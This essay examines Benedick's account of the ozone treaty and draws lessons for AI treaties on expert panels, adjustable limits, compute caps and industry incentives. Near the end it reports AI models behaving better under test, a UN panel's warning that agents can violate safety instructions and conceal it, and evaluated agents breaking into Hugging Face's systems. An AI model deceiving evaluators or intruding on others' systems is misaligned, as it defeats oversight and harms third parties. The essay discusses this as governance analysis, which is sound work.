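# Richard Benedick's "Ozone Diplomacy" as a template for AI treaties

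## The ozone treaty and Benedick's account of it

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that first limited and, after several revisions, phased out the industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries initially signed it. According to the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), which records the memories of American diplomats, the protocol and its parent convention were the first treaties in United Nations history that every state ratified, and the ozone layer over Antarctica is slowly recovering. People who want a treaty on advanced AI often cite the protocol as a precedent. Richard Benedick led the American delegation that negotiated it, and his *Ozone Diplomacy* is the standard insider's explanation of why the talks succeeded.

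### From a chemical hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone makes up less than one part per million of the atmosphere, and nine-tenths of it lies more than six miles up. There it absorbs UV-B, a band of ultraviolet radiation that damages DNA and causes cancer. In 1973, while studying emissions from NASA rockets, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out that chlorine at that height could set off a chain reaction and keep destroying ozone for decades. They thought there was very little chlorine there to worry about. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a source of it.

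CFCs dated from the 1930s, and manufacturers valued them because they are cheap, nonflammable, nontoxic and almost inert. Their inertness also makes them harmful to the ozone layer. Benedick explained to a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs and rain does not wash them out, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine.

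By the 1980s CFCs were used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and the solvents that cleaned microchips. Industry warned that restrictions would put nearly $400 billion of capital investment at risk, a figure that *Contrasting Approaches* (Benedick 1999) repeats from his book. The evidence for restricting CFCs was thin. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the computer models' predictions changed with each refinement.

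Governments began negotiating in Stockholm in 1982, at a bad time. President Reagan's first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had declared ozone depletion a "non-problem", and Benedick (2001), in *Environmental Decision Making and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) with keeping the issue alive then. In March 1985 the talks produced the Vienna Convention, a framework for research and cooperation that set no limits on any chemical. Benedick called it "essentially merely a plea for more research". Three industry associations observed the final session, but no environmental group attended.

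In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% below its level in the 1960s. Talks on a protocol with actual limits opened in December 1986, and about 40 nations took part in four sessions over nine months. At the start, the United States was the only major producer in favour of meaningful controls. Its allies were small producers or importers: Australia, Canada, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union, which together made two-thirds of the world's CFCs, opposed them. Most other governments did not care much either way. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that this was a "rich man's problem" and could have a rich man's solution.

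The protocol opened for signature on September 16, 1987, and entered into force on January 1, 1989. Its original limits were modest compared with later ones and covered five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to fight fires. Industrialised parties only had to freeze halons, but they had to freeze CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut them by 20%, and then by 50%. The Foreign Service Journal's *Climate Change Negotiations* (2010) dates the last step to 1999. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period. By 1990 there was firm evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone, and that year the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phaseout. The list of controlled chemicals eventually grew from eight to more than 90.

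### The book and its five lessons

Benedick left his post soon after the signing, and the State Department lent him to the World Wildlife Fund, an environmental group that also helped publish the book. Harvard University Press brought out the first edition in 1991. It covered events up to the 1990 revisions and ended with advice for the climate talks then beginning. The enlarged edition of 1998 continues the account to just before the treaty's tenth anniversary. The publisher's description of the 2009 electronic edition of *Ozone Diplomacy* lists the additions: the later amendments and faster phaseouts, the disputes between rich and poor countries over money and technology, the black markets in banned CFCs, and a new final chapter on climate change.

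A year after the enlarged edition, Benedick reduced the argument to five lessons. He chose the ones he considered most relevant to the climate negotiations, so the list omits things he knew to be important.

1. Science. Researchers uncovered the threat and then stayed in the process. A consensus among them was necessary but did not suffice; they had to leave their laboratories and share responsibility for the policy that followed from their findings.
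2. Leadership. Most governments were unwilling to do anything meaningful at first, and CFCs last so long in the air that waiting for proof would have cost decades. Somebody had to push.
3. Flexible design. The science could not justify a total ban in 1987, so the negotiators wrote a treaty that parties could tighten in small steps, on the advice of standing expert panels.
4. Innovation by governments and firms together. Replacements for nearly all uses were unavailable at the signing, and the targets gave companies a reason to find them.
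5. Developing countries. Their growth would have swamped the cuts made elsewhere, so the rich states went first and later helped the others with money and technology.

### Leadership, and how nearly it failed

Benedick credits the United States and UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, with leading the effort. Tolba, an Egyptian scientist who ran the agency for 17 years from 1975, could speak to researchers as a colleague and to developing countries as one of their own. Durwood Zaelke, an environmental campaigner quoted in IGSD's *Dr. Mostafa Tolba, Father of Montreal Protocol, Dies at 93* (2016), said Tolba knew "when to lock negotiators in a room until they found a solution". Benedick thought it risky for the head of a secretariat to take personal positions, as Tolba did, and possible only for someone whose standing does not depend on the negotiating governments.

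The United States campaigned to break up the opposition, chiefly the European Community. Benedick believed that the Community took its position largely from a few chemical companies, among them Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and France's Atochem. Company executives often served on official delegations, and the Americans once found a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem letterhead. The Americans therefore bypassed the Community's officials in Brussels and discreetly cultivated Belgium, Denmark and Germany as dissenters within the bloc. They also sent American environmentalists to Britain to have their counterparts raise embarrassing questions in Parliament, and the British government formally protested Benedick's involvement. They offered the Soviet Union joint research between the two countries' space agencies, even though the Cold War was still on, and sent other teams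 to persuade Japan. Both countries joined the American side at Montreal. The Community, isolated and under pressure from its own dissenters, compromised.

Benedick nearly lost his own government's support in the spring and early summer of 1987, when a group of officials, strongest in the Commerce and Justice departments, tried to reverse the American position and have him dismissed. They complained that the position had never been cleared at cabinet level, and they made the delegation argue the science again in what Benedick, in the oral history *Richard Elliott Benedick* (2017), called "kangaroo court hearings". Their leading figure was Donald Hodel, the Interior Secretary. By Benedick's account, Hodel proposed a broad-brimmed hat and sunscreen as an alternative to the treaty. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, which helped the treaty's supporters. George Shultz, the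 Secretary of State, and his deputy defended both the position and Benedick, and Reagan personally decided for strong controls. American industry, which had accepted the principle of international controls in September 1986, stayed out of the fight.

The oral history makes events look more accidental than the phrase "strong and consistent leadership" suggests. Benedick had taken the environment job as a stopgap in 1984, after conservatives forced him out of a post on population policy. Two political candidates for the job then blocked each other for months. The White House never approved Benedick. The State Department announced that it would appoint him unless it heard an objection within five days, and none came. Later a senior EPA official lobbied to take over the delegation, until someone who Benedick assumed worked for that official anonymously mailed Benedick a photocopy of the Clean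 Air Act clause assigning such negotiations to the Secretary of State.

Benedick thought the revolt of 1987 came late because his opponents had ignored the talks, expecting them to fail. If he is right, American leadership was possible partly because most of the cabinet found the subject too obscure to fight over. Negotiators on a subject that cabinets already watch closely would have to win the argument within their own governments before the talks began.

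### The comparison with climate change

The success at Montreal made people want to repeat it. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto on the changing atmosphere called for industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2005. Benedick, who was there and accepted his share of the blame, said that the participants had made the number up. By his account, one percent a year seemed reasonable and 2005 was 17 years away, so they rounded 17% up to 20%. Campaigners and some governments then measured every later proposal against that figure. He considered this "precisely the wrong lesson from the ozone experience".

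Benedick argued that the participants had forgotten the order of events. The first international action on ozone came about ten years before Montreal, when the United States, Canada and a handful of importing countries banned CFCs in spray cans. They coordinated their national rules loosely, without a treaty or a common target. The bans encouraged new products, and emissions soon fell by about 30%. He doubted that governments would have embraced a formal target of that size at the time. In his view, policy measures come first and stimulate technology, and targets work only when they are realistic.

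This usefully corrects the habit of treating the protocol as the beginning of the story, but it is less reliable as a general rule. Benedick himself described spray cans as the one use of CFCs for which feasible alternatives already existed, so the first 30% was the easy part. The harder part did come from targets, set when nobody had replacements for most uses. He told the Senate that those targets were beyond the best technology available in 1987 but "in fact not unrealistic". He was right, but we know that because substitutes were later found. Advice to choose a realistic target is therefore little help to a negotiator who has to set one in advance.

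Benedick then judged that the climate talks fell short on nearly all the other lessons. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to bring their emissions about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, had only 16 ratifications two years after its adoption, mostly from small island states. No strong country or personality had made climate a consistent priority. The negotiators had alienated industry, and the governments that took on difficult targets had been cutting public research on energy. The largest funders' combined spending on it fell by 35% in real terms between 1985 and 1998. Developing countries had made no commitments. He gave good marks only on science, to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he had helped to propose on the model of the ozone assessments. Even there, he thought the possible harms were too vague in timing and place to move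 governments as a damaged ozone layer had.

He conceded that climate is the more complicated problem but denied that this alone explained the difference. He may be right, but the two cases differ in all five of his lessons and in the size of the economic stakes, so comparing them can't by itself show how much handling climate better would have achieved. Industrialised countries accounted for 88% of CFC consumption in 1987 and 98% of production, so a deal among a few of them covered nearly everything. Greenhouse gases come from energy, farming and forests everywhere, and developing countries already produced 44% of emissions in 1995. His proposed remedy, a technology programme with the deep cuts coming later, also relied on analyses from Battelle, the research organisation that then employed him.

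### Benedick as a witness

*Ozone Diplomacy* is a history of one successful treaty, written by a participant. Benedick worked mostly from his own notes and the documents of the negotiations, and spent time at the National Center for Atmospheric Research for the science. That makes the book a better source than his spoken recollections, which, for example, place Hodel in the wrong department. But his notes record what the American delegation saw and intended. He had to infer why other governments gave way, and one of his colleagues inferred a different explanation.

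Robert Reinstein, a trade official, joined the talks in April 1987 and became Benedick's alternate for the final session. In the oral history that ADST edited and published, he describes what were in effect two American delegations. Benedick spent most of his time in back rooms arguing over the percentage and the year, while Reinstein sat in the chair and negotiated the article that had blanks for those two numbers. The negotiations over the article were deadlocked on what the treaty should count.

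The Europeans wanted to limit only production, while the Americans wanted to limit consumption, which they defined as production plus imports minus exports. The choice mattered because Europe exported about 40% of what it made. Suppose a producer makes 100 tonnes, sells 60 at home and exports 40. Under a production limit that falls to 60, it can stop exporting and still supply its home customers in full. The countries that used to buy the other 40 go short, and they can't buy from a rival because every other producer is under a limit too. Under a consumption limit, the producer's home market has to shrink along with everyone else's.

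Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission, whom he knew from steel negotiations, agreed on a solution, which was to control both. This would also let firms shut whole plants and run the remaining ones near capacity. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they got a Swedish delegate to do so. Reinstein recalls in the ADST account that Brussels agreed fairly easily. The EPA resisted, and he was still overcoming its opposition during the last week in Montreal.

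Benedick describes the Community as forced into a compromise, while Reinstein describes it as accepting a formula it found tolerable. The accounts are partly compatible, because the dinner settled what to measure but not how far to cut, and pressure may well have decided the size of the cut. Reinstein is no more neutral than Benedick, since each man's account centers on his own role, and Reinstein also misdates the 50% cut to 1992. Still, a reader who had only Benedick's five lessons would not guess that trade bargaining had held up the treaty, or that trade restrictions on non-parties took up so much of his deputy's time.

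Reinstein and Benedick also differ about the Antarctic ozone hole. Reinstein calls its discovery one of the big events affecting the negotiations. Benedick insists that scientists advised the delegation to leave it out, because its cause was still unknown and a case built on it might collapse. Everybody may have had the hole in mind even though it was left out of the official argument. If so, the treaty was less far ahead of the evidence than Benedick liked to claim.

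Reinstein is most critical of the campaign against the Europeans. He thought Benedick took their position personally and treated Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Community's top environment official, as an enemy of the environment, when ICI simply had no substitutes ready and feared losing its market to companies that did. He says the bad feeling outlasted the treaty, and that when the Europeans held the greener position in the climate talks, they made things as difficult for the Americans as they could. Benedick does not include this resentment in his own list of what went wrong with climate diplomacy.

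## Expert assessment and adjustable limits

Two of Benedick's five lessons, those on science and flexible design, depend on each other. The treaty's limits had to be adjustable because governments set them before anyone had shown that CFCs did harm.

### Action before proof

Benedick wrote in 1999 that throughout the negotiations there was "absolutely no scientific evidence" that CFCs had destroyed ozone or that the predicted harm to people and crops had begun. The case for controls came from chemical theory and computer models. Benedick told the Senate that the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at their existing level. The few ground-level measurements of UV-B showed it decreasing rather than increasing.

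The only measured ozone loss was over Antarctica, and it did not fit the theory. The models predicted slow thinning over the middle latitudes, not a sudden collapse over the pole each spring, and scientists could think of causes other than CFCs. The hole also shrank in 1986, just before the talks on the protocol opened. For these reasons, the scientists advised leaving it out.

Many accounts give the hole a larger role. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, for example, describes the protocol as "spurred on" by the hole's discovery. The political scientist Karen Litfin tried to reconcile the two versions in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), which the policy scholar Edward Parson reviewed in *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997). She accepted that the negotiators claimed not to be considering the hole, but argued that it changed which interpretations of the science people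 would accept. The models could not determine policy by themselves, because their results depended on how fast CFC use would grow. In 1986 the debate turned to what would happen if production kept growing for decades. Litfin thought the discovery of the hole made this framing easier to accept, even though the theory behind it did not explain the hole. She also stressed the influence of "knowledge brokers", junior officials with technical training who explained the science to the negotiators and chose interpretations that suited their side.

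Parson thought her evidence weighed against Benedick's account of the talks as driven by science. He also noted that she didn't propose or test a specific rival explanation, so we can't learn from her book how much the ozone hole mattered. But her reading explains why Benedick and Reinstein could remember the same talks so differently.

The evidence supports Benedick's order of events. While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, an expedition was measuring gases over Antarctica. About two weeks after the signing, the expedition announced high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international review of all earlier measurements, found that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had declined between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were to blame for the losses there and in Antarctica. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating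 Chlorofluorocarbons*, also places major changes in scientific understanding after the treaty's adoption.

However, before they had proof, governments agreed only to freeze halons and to halve CFCs over about a decade. They agreed on a complete phaseout in 1990, after they had proof. So the precedent is for governments to adopt a moderate limit based on a good theory and a frightening anomaly. If a moderate limit on AI were too weak to prevent the harm, governments might tighten it too late.

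### From a panel's report to a binding limit

By 1988 the parties had a four-step procedure under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) for making adjustments in response to new findings.

1. Report. The parties convene panels of experts and must reassess the limits at least every four years. Article 6, which NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, quotes in its summary of the 1994 assessment, requires them to use the available "scientific, environmental, technical, and economic information".
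2. Proposal. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. Vote. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.
4. Effect. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary announces it.

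The double majority dates from 1990. Under the original rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a change. The 1990 amendment removed that power and gave a veto to each of two blocs, the developing countries and the industrialised countries.

The parties could use adjustments to speed up the phaseout of the original eight chemicals for everybody at once, but adding a chemical to the list takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Adjustments lowered the industrialised countries' limit on CFCs to 25% of the 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. The limit on halons, which the 1987 text had only frozen, fell to zero in 1994. Amendments expanded the list from eight chemicals to more than 90. NOAA counts four assessments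 between 1988 and 1994 that informed these changes.

Benedick thought the panels also made the meetings less confrontational. When the parties disagreed seriously, they sent the options back to the experts for more analysis. Some experts came from industry and knew which replacements were nearly ready. According to the *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), the experts' advice went directly to the member countries, "unedited and uncensored for political convenience".

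The treaty's limits apply to groups of chemicals, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. CFC-11 is the standard and counts as 1.0, while CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8. A country with a baseline of 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 has a weighted total of 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140, so a 50% cut leaves it 70 weighted tonnes to divide between the two. It could keep all 50 tonnes of CFC-113 for its electronics factories, which uses up 40, and cut CFC-11 to 30 tonnes, or it could give up CFC-113 and keep 70 tonnes of CFC-11. The expected damage to the ozone layer is the same, and each country can start with the cuts that cost it least. Halons form a separate group, so a country can't keep using them by cutting more CFCs.

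### Scientific panels on AI

There are now two international assessments of AI. One is the International AI Safety Report, an annual review of the research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which published its second edition in February 2026. The first edition sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, uses that classification for its list of possible AI crises.

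The other assessment comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. The panel first met on March 3, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. It released a preliminary report on July 1 and its first single-topic brief on September 21. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief.

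The preliminary report came close to Benedick's argument for acting early. The panel argued that governments need evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait for conclusive evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Delay was harmful with CFCs because they stay in the air for decades, whereas with AI it is harmful because the technology changes so quickly. The panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Four years, the longest interval the ozone treaty allows between assessments, would contain seven to twelve doublings. Even the two six-month waiting periods for an adjustment add up to a year, or roughly two to three doublings.

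Neither AI assessment is tied to a treaty. The ozone panels report to parties that can vote on a limit at one of their next meetings, whereas governments can read the AI reports and do nothing. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose such a treaty, in the form of a framework convention with separate protocols for particular dangers, a commission to give scientific advice and a council to make political decisions. The division between convention and protocols matches that between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, but they want the convention and its first protocol adopted as soon as possible and improved afterwards.

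An influential panel would also attract political pressure. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before writing the Council on Foreign Relations article, argues that such bodies need both scientific independence and political legitimacy, and decline if they lose the balance between the two.

### What an AI treaty would count

Benedick's account is hard to reconcile with one argument for writing capability thresholds into AI law, which is that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on. In 1987 the measurements of harm showed no clear trend, moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted, or came from Antarctica, which the delegation had agreed not to use as evidence. According to Litfin, even the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere became the common measure only after the signing.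 Governments could measure how much of each chemical they made, imported and exported, so they limited the chemicals and relied on models to predict the harm.

The closest AI equivalent of a tonne of CFCs is the computation used to train a model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published in 2025 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets its limits in this unit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of an existing model if that training used more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get approval, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The drafters call these numbers best guesses.

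The proposed AI treaty would make its numerical thresholds much easier to change than the ozone limits. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of a new international agency could change a threshold immediately for thirty days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the agency's 15-member council. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and, if that failed, decide by a majority of those voting. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. Changes to the purposes of the treaty's articles would need every party to accept them, or at least not object within 90 days.

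This would solve the problem of speed, but it would require a great deal of trust from governments. Under the ozone treaty, every party has a vote on adjustments and normally gets at least a year's warning before they take effect. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to let six council members decide how much computation its companies may use.

Compute is also a weaker proxy for danger than ozone-depleting potential, because a given amount of compute produces a more capable model as training methods and data improve. A tonne of CFC-11 does the same chemistry every year, although scientists may revise their estimates and the ozone treaty lets the parties update the weights by adjustment. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, then after three years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that would have taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Officials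 would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on ability.

The draft deals with this partly by restricting research on better training methods and more efficient chips. The ozone treaty has no such restriction, since its parties wanted as much research as they could get.

### When to relax a limit

The ozone treaty allows its parties to remove a chemical from the list of controlled substances as well as add one. They had little need to decide when to relax a limit, because few people wanted CFCs back once there were good replacements. Limits on AI would hold back medicines, software and economic growth, so governments would want to know from the start how the limits might end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier arms and environmental treaties, including the ozone agreements, and found none that set conditions for ending the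 whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose.

Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO countries and China that caps training compute and raises the cap when some condition is met. This condition is hard to choose. An expiry date is easy to verify but unrelated to the danger, and companies could use the waiting time to prepare for a race. A council of experts could judge whether safety research has advanced far enough, but governments might not accept its answer. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence for raising the cap, because more powerful systems could be dangerous even if limited ones are safe. Similarly, Benedick told the Senate that chlorine concentrations over Antarctica had tripled without affecting ozone until they passed about two parts per billion, when the springtime collapse began.

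Finke recommends postponing the choice. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions for relaxing it, which the parties would then have to agree to. If they could not agree, they might extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members might get about that much warning of a new rival outside the treaty. Finke compares the plan to the Vienna Convention, which also postponed the hard question. But the Vienna governments did research first and set limits afterwards, and Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that.

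Under Finke's proposal, extending the cap requires agreement, so a country that wanted it gone could reject every condition until the cap expired. The ozone treaty avoided this weakness because its limits on CFCs stayed in force unless the parties agreed to change them.

Negotiators could instead write the conditions into the treaty at the outset. Parson considered a similar idea in 1997, for environmental commitments that would take effect automatically after a specified change. He had three objections. Governments may not agree in advance on what to watch for or how to respond. They may later dispute whether the change has happened, and it took ten years to establish that ozone was declining worldwide. Scientists may also learn in the meantime that the trigger or the response was wrong. All three objections apply to an AI treaty that would tighten or relax its limits at a given test score.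 Finke's postponement mainly addresses the third.

Parson worried, conversely, about treaties that can only get stricter. Campaigners for ozone controls pushed hard when public concern was high, and the measures stayed in place when concern fell. That did no harm with CFCs, but Parson pointed out that new knowledge will sometimes favour weaker limits, and he found little research on how to design a treaty that could loosen limits as well as tighten them.

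### Who can see the evidence

Outsiders could check the science of ozone because the chemical companies did not control access to the atmosphere. A government that doubted a result could take its own samples. British scientists found the ozone hole with balloon measurements from a single Antarctic station. American and Japanese satellites missed it, Benedick said, because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the expected range.

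The companies that build frontier AI hold most of the evidence about it. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that regulators largely depend on what developers report or on access developers grant voluntarily. They add that developers have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about what their systems can do, and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. A company might, for example, let an outside evaluator study internal data on how fast its models are improving, but redact the most informative evidence from the published assessment because it could help rivals move faster.

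That may be a good reason, but other scientists could not then check the evaluator's conclusion. A treaty panel would need a legal right to see such data. It would also have trouble giving all the parties its full reasoning, as the ozone panels did, because the evidence that AI is advancing quickly may also show how to advance it.

AI models may also behave better when there are signs that they are being tested. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in September 2026 that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. A panel that relied on test results would have to allow for such behavior. The ozone scientists had no comparable problem with their instruments or chemicals.

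### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that evidence will be enough. They consider binding coordination on AI close to impossible for now, because the United States has no incentive to constrain its own companies through a treaty and China can't accept inspections of confidential models. They argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl accident led to conventions on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. They think agreement may have to wait for an AI crisis, though they do not hope for one, and they advise governments to prepare draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks beforehand.

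Benedick's case is the natural reply, since he told the Senate that the protocol was "preventive action on a global scale" rather than a response to harmful events. This is only partly convincing, because the ozone hole alarmed people whatever the delegations said officially, and the full phaseout came only after there was proof. Still, although nothing like Chernobyl had happened, governments accepted real costs on the basis of a theory and an unexplained loss of ozone over an uninhabited continent.

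The ozone history also supports the Chatham House advice to prepare. When the proof arrived six months after the signing, the treaty already contained a way to tighten its limits, and the parties agreed on a phaseout about two years later. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The panel's brief was ready by September, but there was no AI treaty whose parties could vote on a response.

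## Industry, substitutes and concentrated production

In 1990 the parties could agree to phase out CFCs completely, partly because companies had begun to show that they could do without them. Benedick credited the treaty with this progress. He called the protocol "technology forcing", meaning that it set a requirement nobody could yet meet and so gave firms a reason to find out how.

### How a limit produced replacements

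Before the treaty, firms had little reason to develop replacements for CFCs, which were cheap and worked well. The treaty guaranteed that the CFC market would shrink. As Benedick told the Senate, it signaled to companies that "research into solutions would now be profitable". Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes.

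Rival producers then shared the cost of safety testing. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) describes two joint programmes that thirteen producers founded within months of the signing, one on toxicity and one on environmental effects. Otherwise they mostly competed. In 1988 nobody expected commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators, before 1993. A year later the American company DuPont announced that it would start by the end of 1990.

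Some customers replaced CFCs without waiting for the chemical companies to develop substitutes. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which producers expected to be harder to replace than the common coolants, and the US military required CFC solvents to be used in cleaning the equipment it bought. In 1988 AT&T and Petroferm, a small Florida company, announced a cleaner made from citrus fruit. Other firms changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning, and the telephone equipment maker Nortel was among those that planned to stop using the solvent entirely. By Falkner's figures, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

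Building on Benedick's argument, Falkner argues that progress in the easiest use of CFCs made it politically easier to put pressure on the other uses. European makers of spray cans switched to hydrocarbons within about two years of the signing, and their success let European governments consider stricter limits on CFCs in general before the 1990 revision.

But Falkner doubts that "technology forcing" explains much by itself, because the same treaty affected industries very differently. While electronics firms were giving up CFCs, the use of ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigeration and air conditioning rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Electronics firms used CFCs as solvents, which were a tiny part of their costs and did not end up in the product. Refrigerator makers had built their products around the coolant, worked closely with the companies that sold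 it, and waited for those companies to supply a new one.

### What DuPont stood to gain

Several scholars interviewed for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* describe an easier problem than Benedick does, saying that substitutes were close at hand and the leading producers expected to profit from them. DuPont is the best test of this account because it was the largest producer and changed its position twice.

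In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). When scientists first claimed that CFCs were destroying ozone, the company promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile it campaigned against restrictions. It also spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the decade, according to Falkner. Its chemists found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In 1980, when the EPA proposed extending controls beyond spray cans, DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and users, to oppose the proposal. The Reagan administration showed little interest in new controls, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

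By then CFCs were no longer a very good business. The American ban on their use in spray cans had left producers with too many plants, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to model what would happen if production kept growing. Almost every scenario ended in significant ozone loss, and senior managers accepted that world production should stop rising. The company's environmental manager also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted, a reasonable fear since the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a chemical without proof of harm. An international limit, unlike an American one, would also bind the Europeans. In September 1986 the Alliance announced its support for international controls, and DuPont followed.

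Producers also stood to profit from limits on CFCs. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the common CFCs, and few companies could make them. Customers would complain but pay, because coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If a $500 refrigerator contained $2 worth of coolant, a tenfold price increase would add $18, or less than 4%. However, nobody would pay ten times as much while the old coolant was still on sale, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. Limits would also raise the price of the remaining CFCs. A DuPont manager quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

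DuPont's second change came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported and the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman said it had acted as soon as there was hard evidence. Falkner objects that the panel prescribed no policy and that most industries using CFCs kept defending the 50% cut. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and that the findings only made it move faster. They seem right to me about the timing, but the science still mattered, because without it there would have been no threat of regulation in 1986.

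The producers knew which chemicals to try as replacements for CFCs, but they had not finished testing them or built the plants. In March 1988 company officials said replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were still at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Benedick was right that substitutes for most uses were not yet on sale. But the treaty mostly forced companies to finish developing chemicals they had already identified, which is much easier than forcing them to invent new ones.

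Benedick attributes American industry's change of position to the growing scientific consensus. Maxwell and Briscoe draw the more practical lesson that regulators should look for companies that would gain from a rule and form coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Those companies may gain less than they hope. Electronics firms abandoned DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, and in 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the replacements.

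### A favourable case

The United States may also have led the negotiations because it expected to gain so much. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2008) argues that the country accepted the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol because of their perceived costs and benefits. He later argued that Reagan had recognised how much the country would gain from avoided cancers alone, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012).

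The Center for Progressive Reform's *Double Duty* reports an EPA estimate that every dollar spent on protecting the ozone layer brings Americans $20 in health benefits, for a total of about $4.2 trillion between 1990 and 2165, which implies costs of about $210 billion. The estimate is for ozone protection in general, so it doesn't show what Reagan's advisers expected from the 1987 limits. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, doubted that such analysis is reliable and thought the comparison played down the differences between the two problems. Benedick told the Senate that the existing tools of economic analysis could be "deceptive indicators", especially for harm far in the future.

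If Sunstein is right, a government considering an AI treaty would want a similar calculation, but it would be much harder. Officials could estimate how many extra skin cancers a thinner ozone layer would cause, but experts on AI disagree enormously about the probability of a catastrophe. The calculation would also have to include the loss of inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

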